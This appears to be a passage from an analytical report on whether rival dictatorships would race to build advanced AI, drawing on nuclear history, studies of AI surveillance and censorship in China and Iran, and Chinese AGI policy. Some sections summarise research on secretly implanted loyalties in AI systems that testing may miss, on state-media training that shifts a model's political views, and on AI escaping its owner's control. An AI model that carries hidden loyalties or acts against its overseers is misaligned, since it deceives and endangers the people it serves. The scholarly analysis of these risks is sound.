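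In March, China had ignored Soviet nuclear threats made over the radio and in newspapers. It took them seriously after 27 August, when the head of the CIA told reporters about the soundings. The government ordered citizens to dig shelters and mobilised the border provinces, and in September it agreed to the border talks that Moscow had been demanding. Then its leaders began to worry that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In mid-October Mao and the other leaders left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so.

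Those forces would not have been much use. The CIA estimated them at fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, and Mao had said the year before that China was in a sense still a non-nuclear power. China instead threatened an endless ground war, which Soviet leaders took seriously. According to a senior Soviet official who later defected, the Politburo was terrified that millions of Chinese might cross the border.

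It is uncertain whether the Soviet Union ever meant to attack. Gerson found no evidence that it seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, and he thinks the threats were meant to force China to negotiate. Burr leaves open the possibility that Davydov was testing the American response to real plans. The US State Department put the chance of an attack at well under half, partly because Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon and China could rebuild afterwards. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought the Soviets would not ask such questions lightly. Either way, the threats got China to negotiate over the border but did not stop its weapons programme.

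China kept building, first without Soviet help and then under Soviet threats, which supports the claim about rival dictatorships. But the two countries did not race. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) attributes Mao's small arsenal to his belief that China could not catch up with the superpowers. He saw no point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures." China could afford a handful of bombs, which offered some protection, and its force remained far smaller than the Soviet one for decades.

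### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence in South America since the nineteenth century, and by the late 1970s generals governed both. Each refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy reactors and fuel technology from West Germany, under international inspection, and its armed forces soon started a parallel programme closed to inspectors. In 1978 Argentina began a secret plant in Patagonia to enrich uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, if enriched enough, a bomb. Historians still disagree about whether either government decided to build a bomb.

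The generals themselves began to cooperate. In October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná River, and in May 1980 Brazil's president, General João Figueiredo, flew to Buenos Aires and signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation. When Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, Brazil leaned towards Argentina. In November 1983 the outgoing Argentine junta revealed its enrichment plant to Figueiredo and then to the public.

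Both countries continued their sensitive work despite this. Argentina was building its secret plant the whole time, and Brazil's navy was developing centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The two militaries had agreed to cooperate on the open parts of their programmes while keeping the rest to themselves.

Argentina and Brazil allowed real inspection of their nuclear programs only after military rule ended, in December 1983 in Argentina and in March 1985 in Brazil. The new civilian presidents toured each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, ceremonially closed a deep shaft that the air force had dug in the Amazon, apparently for nuclear tests. In July 1991 the two countries signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosives and set up a joint agency in which inspectors from each country check the other's sites. That December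 they also let in the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The simplest explanation is that neither side was very afraid. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) quote Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." His navy was working on enrichment, so he had reasons to sound harmless, but his claim fits the historical record fairly well, as the two countries had not fought each other since the 1850s.

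Democracy is another possible reason, but it can't explain what happened in 1980 or why Brazil kept its military programme secret for two years after the generals left power. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues instead that leaders who want foreign trade and investment have too much to lose by building nuclear weapons, while leaders who shut their economies off can bear the consequences. That fits the presidents who completed the deal in 1991, both of whom were opening their economies, but it fits Figueiredo less well.

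The case shows that two mutually suspicious military governments can start to reassure each other before either becomes a democracy. It is much weaker evidence that they would have let inspectors in. If either had thought the other was close to a bomb, the 1980 meeting might never have happened.

### Iraq and Iran

Iraq and Iran were the pair most afraid of each other. Saddam Hussein's Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, a year after the Islamic revolution there, and the war lasted until August 1988. Iraq began using mustard gas on a large scale in 1983 and added nerve agents in 1984. Iran started its own chemical weapons programme in response. It later told international inspectors that it had ended the programme after the ceasefire, and in 1997 it ratified the treaty that bans such weapons. American officials have doubted that Iran declared everything. Still, this is about the clearest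 example of one dictatorship arming because another had, and Iran seems largely to have stopped when the danger passed.

The nuclear evidence is harder to interpret. Iran's revolutionary leaders abandoned most of the shah's nuclear programme in 1979. They revived it in the middle of the war with Iraq, while Iraqi aircraft were bombing their unfinished reactors at Bushehr, and in 1987 they bought centrifuge designs and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Iranian aircraft attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in the first days of the war, and Israel destroyed it in 1981. Saddam then moved the work to secret sites. Inspectors who arrived after his defeat in the 1991 Gulf War found a much larger programme than outsiders had realised, and dismantled it.

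In December 2007 the American intelligence agencies jointly reported with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Their definition of the programme covered warhead design and any secret enrichment, but not the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian. American forces had overthrown Iran's rival, Saddam Hussein, in April 2003. Did Iran stop because he was gone?

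The timing and wartime origin of Iran's nuclear weapons programme suggest that it was meant to counter Iraq. Inspectors had dismantled Saddam's nuclear work more than a decade before he was captured, but Iran could not be sure of that, and Saddam wanted to keep it unsure. He later told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering how weak he was than about what the Americans might do. His silence may have made Iran build faster, as Khrushchev's boast about Soviet missiles had made the Americans do.

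The intelligence agencies favored outside pressure after exposure as the explanation. In August 2002 Iranian exiles revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In September 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency gave Iran until the end of October to account for its nuclear work, and on 21 October the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany reached a deal in Tehran. The timing of this pressure fits an autumn halt better than Saddam's fall in April does. A third possibility is that Iran feared it would be invaded next, since more than a hundred thousand American soldiers were now on its western border.

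It is also possible that Iran did not really give anything up. Documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 describe plans to break up the programme and continue some of the research under civilian cover. On this view, Iran kept enrichment, the slowest and most expensive part, and put aside the part that would be hardest to explain to an inspector.

Pressure probably explains the month, and Saddam's fall may help explain why Iran's leaders gave in to it. But fear of Iraq doesn't seem to have been Iran's only motive, because by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the level that bombs need, even though Baghdad had a friendly government. Iran's main enemies by then were the United States and Israel.

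Saddam's end also discouraged restraint. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* notes that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes, who must be Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, lost their regimes and their lives within a decade. Rulers who remember this have a personal reason to keep a weapon even if no neighbour threatens them.

### Dictatorship or rivalry?

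We can't tell from these three cases whether dictatorship or rivalry drives a weapons programme, because the governments that started the programmes were authoritarian and had rivals. To separate the two causes, we need enough examples of dictatorships without serious rivals, and of rivals that are not dictatorships, to compare them.

Two early statistical studies found that external threats made nuclear programmes more likely. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, assembled a data set that divides the path to the bomb into exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They used hazard models to estimate how likely a country was to take each step in a given year if it had not already done so. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke independently built a similar data set and published their results in 2007. Neither study found that being a democracy made much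 difference, and Jo and Gartzke thought other scholars had greatly exaggerated the influence of domestic politics.

Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, thought this comparison hid differences by grouping personalist regimes with dictatorships in which colleagues can remove the leader. They identified personalist regimes using eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. By their measure, Mao and Stalin were personalist rulers and Khrushchev was not. They then examined how often each kind of regime was pursuing nuclear weapons in every year from 1946 to 2009, using both existing sets of dates.

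| Source of the programme dates | Personalist regimes | All other regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and Way (updated) | 7% of years | 2.1% of years |
| Jo and Gartzke | 5.4% of years | 2.7% of years |

The gap widened when Way and Weeks allowed for military and economic strength and left out countries too small to attempt a bomb. The odds that a personalist regime was pursuing nuclear weapons were then 4.95 times those of other regimes on one set of dates and 6.11 times on the other. If another regime had a 2 per cent chance of pursuing them, a comparable personalist regime would have a chance of roughly 9 or 11 per cent.

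Personalist rulers might spend more years seeking nuclear weapons because they are slow to get them. Braut-Hegghammer notes in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* that many dictators have sought them and some have failed spectacularly. Libya tried from 1970 to 2003, and a long failure adds more years to the count than a quick success does. Way and Weeks therefore ran a separate test that looked only at when programmes began. In its simplest version, personalist regimes were 2.49 times as likely as others to start one in a given year. This result is less certain, because only 17 programmes began under one set of dates and 15 under the other. Some versions of the test were not statistically significant by the usual standard, though the estimated effect was in the same direction in all of them.

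The effect of personalism is hard to separate from that of rivalry, because earlier research had found that personalist dictators get into more conflicts than other rulers. If a dictator's recklessness creates a rivalry, which then gives him a reason to want the bomb, holding rivalry constant hides part of his regime's effect. Way and Weeks therefore used the number of neighbours a country has as a stand-in for danger, since dictators don't choose how many countries border their own. More neighbours did mean more nuclear programmes, at least in the simpler versions of the model, and personalism also mattered.

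They then controlled for rivalry directly anyway, using three different lists of long-running rivalries, one at a time, and then a count of military disputes. The effect of personalism stayed about the same or grew. It also held when they dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya in turn. So one-man rule, rather than authoritarian government in general, seems to matter independently of rivalry.

This evidence partly supports the claim about rival dictatorships and partly undercuts it. If a personalist ruler wants a bomb to protect himself from overthrow, as Way and Weeks argue, he may want it whether or not a neighbouring dictator has one. Ending the neighbour's programme would then do less to stop him than the trust dilemma suggests. But even personalist regimes were not pursuing nuclear weapons in at least 93 per cent of the years in the table. Some lacked the money or the skill, but "they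 would simply keep building" still poorly describes what most dictators have done.

Personalist regimes rose from 23 per cent of autocracies in 1988 to 40 per cent in 2010, according to CNAS (2021), an American security think tank. Its figures end there, but it thinks the trend has continued.

All these nuclear studies look at countries individually. They can show that countries with rivals and countries with personalist regimes are more likely to start a programme, but we need studies of pairs of countries to tell whether two rival dictatorships push each other to build weapons more than a dictatorship and a democracy would.

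In *Dictatorial Peace?*, Peceny, Beer and Sanchez-Terry (2002) studied pairs of regimes since the Second World War to see whether dictatorships keep the peace with one another as democracies seem to. They found that no two personalist dictators and no two military regimes had gone to war with each other. But these pairs got into armed disputes, which include threats and border clashes, as often as mixed pairs did. In a follow-up, *Peaceful Parties and Puzzling Personalists*, Peceny and Beer (2003) found that single-party states were less likely to start such disputes with personalist dictators.

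The record of no wars is weak evidence that dictators have less to fear from each other, because it depends heavily on how regimes are classified. The Iran-Iraq war does not count against it because the data set classes Iran as something other than personalist, even under Ayatollah Khomeini. China and Vietnam, both single-party states, fought in 1979. Pairs of neighbouring dictatorships of the same kind are also fairly rare, so luck may have played a part. States also arm against what a rival might do, even if no war follows. The Soviet Union and China never fought a full-scale war, but Mao fled his capital for fear of a Soviet attack.

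Scholars had argued for decades about whether arms races lead to war. In a 2011 article, Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl suspected that the debate had stalled because it ignored the history between the states involved. They found that arms races went with a higher risk of war between long-standing rivals, but not between other states. The rivals they studied included both democracies and dictatorships, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of dictatorship. It suggests that in judging whether Russia and China, for example, would race each other, their shared history should count at least as much as their lack of free elections.

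### How far do weapons resemble AI?

Nuclear weapons cost a great deal and earn nothing. Way and Weeks cite an estimate that North Korea was spending $700 million a year on its nuclear weapons, nearly 2 per cent of its economy and about the share that an average country spends on its entire armed forces. A ruler needs a strong reason to spend that much, and most have not had one. AI can pay for itself, so even a regime with no enemies might build it to sell abroad or to run its factories. Fewer dictatorships would therefore probably do without AI than did without nuclear weapons. But a regime could make good money from systems that write software or read X-rays without attempting a superintelligence that might escape its control.

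Commerce also makes AI harder to withhold. Khrushchev could cut off China's supply of nuclear expertise because every Soviet adviser worked for the Soviet state. Private companies sell AI services across borders, and some publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. No government can take back weights once they are published. Chips are easier to withhold, like the equipment that never reached China in 1960, because only a few factories in the world can make the best ones. But the Soviet embargo came after China had learned the basics, and it delayed the bomb without preventing it.

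Mao's willingness to settle for a small arsenal may not carry over to AI either. A weak state can frighten a strong one with only a few nuclear bombs, because even one that gets through can destroy a city. It is much less clear that a second-rate AI would protect a state from a first-rate one. If Shulman and Armstrong are right that the leader in an intelligence explosion could disarm its rivals, it would not, and a weaker state would have to compete with the leader or find some other defence. China's other defence in 1969 was its enormous army, which worked only because the Soviet Union had no way to neutralise it.

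Argentina, Brazil and Iran could all stop short of a nuclear weapon while keeping the technology behind it, because turning enriched uranium into a bomb takes a lot of work and inspectors know roughly what that work looks like. The line between ordinary and dangerous AI development is harder to draw. A regime that wanted to reassure its neighbour might not know what to give up, and the neighbour might not know what to look for.

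The largest difference between these weapons and advanced AI is that a warhead may explode by accident, but it will not make plans. None of the rulers in these cases had to worry that his own weapon might turn on him, so their behaviour is almost no evidence of how much that fear would restrain a dictator who took it seriously. Germ weapons come a little closer, since they can kill the people who make them. The Soviet Union ran a secret programme in breach of the ban it had signed in 1972, and carried on after anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. But the victims lived far from Moscow, and anthrax could not have seized power from the Soviet leadership.

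## Does advanced AI protect a dictator or endanger him?

A dictator's interests can differ from his country's. A well-trained army helps a country win wars, but it can also overthrow the dictator. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, while foreign intervention removed only 16. A dictator who wants to stay in office therefore has reason to judge an AI system by whether it helps him do so, and he may worry more about his own generals than about a neighbour's.

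The longer a dictator rules by force, the further his interests may diverge from his country's. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, models a dictator who represses his opponents. Repression makes him safer for now but makes losing power worse for him, so he starts choosing subordinates for loyalty over competence. He then makes worse decisions because nobody well informed is in a position to stop him.

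A dictator who has to choose between competent and loyal subordinates might get both qualities from AI. But he would have to be sure that the AI and the people who maintain it are loyal.

### What AI does for a ruler

Governments used to need a great many people to watch a population. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, describe how security agencies now use AI to sift private messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than people could. As advanced models become cheaper to run, poorer governments can afford to do the same. Feldstein and Joshi also report that the average country's digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. That rise is weak evidence about AI, because the score also covers internet shutdowns and disinformation, which don't require AI.

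Repression also takes people who are willing to use force. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd or may even join it, which drones under reliable control will not do. Von Knebel (2026) argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that rulers historically gave ordinary people the vote partly because they needed them, first as soldiers in mass armies and later as educated workers. Automation would weaken both needs. He also expects automated armed forces to make coups less likely.

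Iran shows why a ruler might value this. Its government installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but the cameras did much less for the regime than the men who were prepared to shoot. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces despite the cameras. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the regime survived through live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

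### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence that AI helps a dictatorship control its people comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of Chinese police. It examines whether unrest leads local police to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases work, and how they affect the companies that win the contracts. It uses news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, nearly three million government contracts, and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition firms.

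The study compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or roughly 18 incidents, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is about 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

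A fast-growing city might have more protests and more police technology without one causing the other. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to deal with this. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether a city's residents protest too, but it shouldn't affect police budgets in any other way. Unrest predicted from the weather had a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

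It was harder to check whether the technology worked, because places with more unrest buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when the weather favoured unrest. An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of that weather on unrest by about a quarter, and AI bought together with high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of its four versions it was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

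The contracts also helped the industry. In the two years after its first police contract in a restive area, a firm produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and about five of them were for commercial customers. These firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from a civilian agency in a similarly restive place.

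The buyers were responding to their own citizens, so China would probably go on buying this kind of AI even if every foreign rival gave it up. But Beraja and colleagues studied only facial recognition, mostly before large language models existed, and they could not tell whether the police contracts drew money and talent away from other kinds of AI. They also warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression.

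### Why prediction is harder than recognition

Facial recognition works best when the police already have a suspect. Finding unknown dissidents is much harder because there are so few of them. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a real threat.

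If the government makes the system less sensitive, it misses real opponents, but if it makes the system more sensitive, it harasses people who had been loyal and gives them a grievance. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and they think regimes swing from one error to the other. During the covid pandemic, Chinese phone apps gave people a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. That November, protests against the pandemic controls broke out in several cities, and on 7 December Beijing abruptly loosened the controls, while detaining some protesters.

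The health codes are an imperfect example, because their main fault in Henan was that officials abused them, and Beijing also had economic reasons to end the lockdowns. Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in saying that better AI cannot solve the problem. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, the same scan would produce about ten false alarms alongside the ten real threats. A general model could also read the files of all 10,000 suspects, which would take human officers months. The remaining difficulties would come from people, who change their slang and leave their phones at home, and from local officials, who alter the data to please their superiors.

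Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising despite the surveillance. They accept that there might have been even more without it, so their point is compatible with Beraja and colleagues' findings. They expect AI to help aspiring autocrats more than established ones, because a new strongman can buy systems that China took decades to build.

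Protesters can use technology too. Feldstein and Joshi mention Nepal and Bangladesh, where young people with smartphones and social media forced their leaders from office, and Hungary, where exposing corruption helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. Because these examples are mostly about phones and the internet, they show that a regime can lose control of a communications technology, but not that AI in particular favours the opposition.

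### The cost of censoring AI

Unlike a surveillance camera, a chatbot can criticise the government. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, a Wall Street Journal article (Woo, 2025), reported that Chinese leaders regard AI as crucial to the country's economic and military future but also fear it could destabilise society.

Many of China's content requirements are in *Cybersecurity Technology*, a national standard that the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in April 2025 and that took effect that November. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, it covers generative AI services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities." Developers must check samples of their training data and then test the finished model. To pass, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a model must give acceptable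 answers to at least 90 per cent of 1,000 test questions and refuse at least 95 per cent of 300 questions that it should not answer.

The work can be heavier than those numbers suggest. According to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, regulators wanted companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. They also wanted 5,000 to 10,000 questions for the model to refuse, about half on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Companies had to cut off anyone who asked three improper questions in a row or five in a day.

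If each of 70,000 questions took five minutes to write and check, the job would take about 5,800 hours, or three years of one person's work. That is trivial for a company like Alibaba but a nuisance for a start-up. By late 2025, Woo reported, companies could pay specialised agencies to help them pass a 2,000-question ideological test. *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how far companies will follow the standards as they rush to release new models.

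These figures don't measure how much censorship reduces a model's abilities. Filtering removes some useful text, and a company that fears the regulator may release its models later or restrict them more. But a model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen massacre could still be excellent at designing chips. Censorship is therefore a handicap in building AI under a dictatorship, and there is little sign so far that it is large enough to stop anyone.

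### A ruler who believes his own propaganda

Censorship could do more damage to the ruler's own judgement. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that dictators lack the elections and free press that tell democratic leaders when a policy is failing. A dictator may use machine learning as a substitute, to learn what people think without letting them say it openly, but the data come from frightened citizens and from officials who want promotion. If he acts on those data, he changes what people dare to do and say next, and their behaviour produces new data that seem to confirm he was right.

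China has had trouble with this kind of feedback before. It built an online disease-reporting system after the SARS outbreak of 2003, but when covid appeared, officials in Wuhan kept telling Beijing there were no new cases until local political meetings were over. In Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved poor villagers into city flats to improve the statistics. AI played little part in these failures, so they show only that modern technology doesn't always stop bad information. They don't test Farrell and colleagues' prediction that AI would make the problem worse.

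There is now some direct evidence that propaganda gets into AI models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 model extra training on 6,400 news articles scripted by the Chinese state. Its answers about Beijing were then friendlier than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. After 64,000 articles, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

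The researchers also found signs of state media in the training data of American models. When they asked GPT-4o the same political questions in Chinese and English, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 per cent of the time. So a ruler may get flattering answers even from a foreign model that wasn't designed to flatter him.

A dictator might keep an uncensored model for his own use. The Chinese standard seems to allow this, because it covers services that could sway the public. But someone would still have to show him the unwelcome answers, and he would have to trust the model over his own security chief.

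If a ruler's advisers and his software both exaggerate a foreign threat, he may build advanced AI faster than a well-informed ruler would.

### Who controls the machines?

A coup usually needs many people, including soldiers to seize buildings and civil servants to keep the country running afterwards. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could replace those people and let a much smaller group take power. A leader might insist on AI systems that obey only him. Engineers might secretly train a system to serve somebody else, or a few insiders might gain exclusive access to AI that can plan operations, break into computers and design weapons.

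They worried about this even in established democracies, but it applies to dictatorships as well. A dictator would want an army of machines that obeyed only him, but he almost certainly can't build or inspect them himself. He has to trust a small number of engineers and officers, and if one of them has hidden a second loyalty in the software, ordinary testing may not find it. A plot that once needed a thousand officers might then need only a dozen programmers, so Von Knebel's prediction of fewer coups holds only if the ruler actually controls the machines.

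Dictators have long protected themselves from their armies by dividing their security forces, so that a presidential guard watches the regular troops and a secret police watches both. A ruler could do the same with AI by using several developers and letting none of them run the whole system. But this would split his chips and best engineers, a serious handicap if he is trying to beat a foreign rival. He could also watch private companies more closely. Since March 2022, China has required major platforms to register details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion.

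If a dictator lost control of an advanced AI, he would have even fewer defences. Dictators keep subordinates in line with money, fear and purges, and it is not obvious that any of these would work on a superintelligence. His officials might also hide early accidents from him, as officials in Wuhan hid the first covid cases. China's content rules are good evidence that the Party fears what AI might tell the public, but much weaker evidence that it fears AI could take power.

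### Would a dictator settle for narrow AI?

If general AI could act against its owner, a sensible dictator might buy only face-recognition cameras and obedient drones. The claim that rival dictatorships would keep building advanced AI to counter each other would then fail, because it concerns general AI. The Chinese police purchases and the censorship of chatbots are both consistent with this.

But narrow systems aren't necessarily safer for a ruler. A disloyal general with a fleet of armed drones could quickly depose him, even if the drones can't hold a conversation. Those drones are at least as dangerous to him as a chatbot that truthfully answers a student's question about 1989.

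General AI is also better than narrow AI at some of the work a dictator most wants done. Police can use a face-matching program to identify who attended a meeting, but a general model could read everything the participants had written and suggest which of them might become informers. It could also advise him on the economy or check his generals' war plans, and unlike a brilliant minister, it might not try to replace him. This would be especially useful to a ruler who has filled his government with loyal but mediocre officials.

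China's policy fits a preference for AI that is both general and obedient. Beijing lets companies release public chatbots after a political test rather than banning them, and Woo reports that it wants these chatbots to remain competitive with American ones. The standard also checks that a model does not refuse too many harmless questions, which suggests that regulators care whether it is useful.

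A ruler could still welcome today's general models and refuse to build a superintelligence. The danger of losing control grows with the system's abilities, and today's models may already give him most of the domestic benefits he needs. This is probably the best version of the argument that self-interest would restrain him. It works only if he can recognise the dangerous step before he takes it and his engineers are willing to warn him.

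### Fear at home and fear abroad

A dictator who fears his own AI may still build it because he fears a rival's more. In Svolik's figures, foreigners rarely remove dictators, which seems to count against this. But such removals may be rare partly because dictators maintain armies to keep foreigners out. If a rival's superintelligence could make those armies useless, the figures would be a poor guide to the danger from abroad.

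A ruler's domestic motive for building advanced AI matters a great deal to any agreement between rivals, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that building it adds 10 percentage points to his chance of losing power, because the system or its operators may turn on him, but reduces the danger from a foreign rival by 8 points and the danger of revolt at home by 6. He builds, because the total reduction of 14 points is larger than the 10 points of added risk. If he can be sure that the rival has stopped, only the 6-point reduction at home remains, so he should stop too. But if AI reduced the danger of revolt by 12 points, he would build whatever his rival did.

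Timing could help distinguish the two motives. Beraja and colleagues could connect purchases to unrest because they knew when both happened. Researchers could similarly check whether a regime's spending on frontier AI jumps after protests at home or after a rival releases a better model. If spending jumps only after a rival's release, fear of foreign rivals is the better explanation.

Cases where the two fears conflict would also help show which is stronger. Suppose a Chinese company builds a model that outperforms every foreign one but fails the political test. If regulators relax the test to get the model into use, they are probably more worried about foreign competition than about their own public. Holding it back for a year would suggest the opposite. Similarly, a ruler who divides his best chips among agencies that spy on one another is accepting a slower programme to protect himself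 from a coup.

Budgets alone won't show whether a ruler is building AI to counter rivals or to control his own people. A security chief who wants better surveillance can say he needs it against foreign spies, and the same data centre can serve the police and the army. The most direct test would be whether the ruler stopped building after a rival had stopped in a way he could verify.

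## Is China trying to build AI that surpasses humans?

Nobody can yet observe whether China would stop building advanced AI if its rivals did, because they haven't stopped. Evidence of its intentions has to come from official plans, speeches, budgets and chips. China's intentions matter more than any other dictatorship's because it is the only authoritarian state whose companies make models near the frontier. If China isn't trying to build AGI, then no dictatorship that could build it soon is trying to, and the claim that rival dictatorships would keep building it to counter each other fails without our needing to examine their rivalry.

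The question has to be answered separately for China's government and its companies. A founder who promises superintelligence may be trying to raise money, and a ministry that writes about "general" AI may only want better factory software.

### The case that China wants AI for its economy

The government's main AI programme aims to get people to use AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI+ plan, which covers science, industry, consumer products and public administration. Its headline targets are for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet both targets without building anything close to AGI.

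In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI will change everything. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but its executive summary does not. Qian thinks officials who support robotics are probably worried about low birth rates and a shrinking workforce. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* likewise argues that Beijing puts long-term development first and that talk of a race is misleading.

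Local officials have similar incentives. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, lists jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability among the things that count in a regional leader's assessment. A mayor with those targets would probably prefer a robot factory to a laboratory that might produce AGI in ten years.

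China also has no visible crash programme. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China starts pooling its compute in a single national project in 2026. The reasoning is that a country with fewer chips can still catch up if it concentrates them. Without pooling, even DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, had barely 1 per cent of the world's advanced compute. In late 2026, however, Chinese developers are still competing with one another for chips and customers. A secret project is possible, but it would have to take chips from companies that already complain of having too few, and somebody would probably notice.

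Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba's planned spending per year is about a ninth of the average for those four. This gap is weaker evidence about China's aims than it looks, because Chinese companies can't freely buy the best chips and the state pays for some data centres.

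After Washington relaxed its export controls on the H200, a powerful chip made by the American company Nvidia, Beijing limited imports of it to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. If Beijing had expected AGI within two years and thought the winner would dominate the world, it would surely have bought every H200 it could get. Limiting imports could make sense, though, if it expected the contest to last ten or twenty years.

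### The case that it wants AGI

The fullest argument on the other side is Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. It starts with the 2017 national AI plan, which listed theories of general AI and systems that generalise well among its research goals. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that scientists should explore AI's uncharted frontiers. In 2020 the city of Beijing and national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with the core abilities of the human mind. City measures in 2023 called for new paths toward AGI. On this reading, AI+ is part of the same strategy, because wide use of AI brings in money and public support while frontier research continues.

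The institute is good evidence that the state pays for AGI research. Other parts of the argument depend on treating any "general" model as a step towards AGI. In June 2025, for example, the industry ministry told officials to plan for both general-purpose and industry-specific large models. The Jamestown Foundation reads this as AGI entering national industrial strategy, but the ministry would have used the same words if it only wanted chatbots in factories. The foundation also concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018.

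Xi returned to the subject in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 model showed that a Chinese company could come close to the leading American ones. He urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, and called for advances in basic theory and for hardware and software that China controls. The Jamestown Foundation considers this a tacit endorsement of AGI. That seems too strong, since a leader could say the same about electric cars or batteries.

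The choice of speaker at that meeting may be more revealing. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo. According to Qian, Zheng thinks AGI will have to sense, act on and adapt to its surroundings, including the people in them, as well as process data. So China's leaders have heard from at least one scientist who takes AGI seriously, though we don't know whether he persuaded them.

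The Five-Year Plan is the clearest official text, but even its translation is disputed. It tells officials to "explore pathways toward the development of" *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase could refer to AGI or to something like today's chatbots. Qian accepts that "general-purpose" was a safe translation in 2017. But the next sentence of the 2026 plan deals separately with "general-purpose large models", which suggests that the drafters meant something else by the first phrase.

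This argument about what the words mean is persuasive, but it doesn't show how much the government cares. "Explore" is a mild verb, and the sentence includes no date or budget. On the evidence so far, AGI is an official research goal in China, but a much lower priority than AI adoption. None of these texts makes superintelligence a state goal.

### What the companies want

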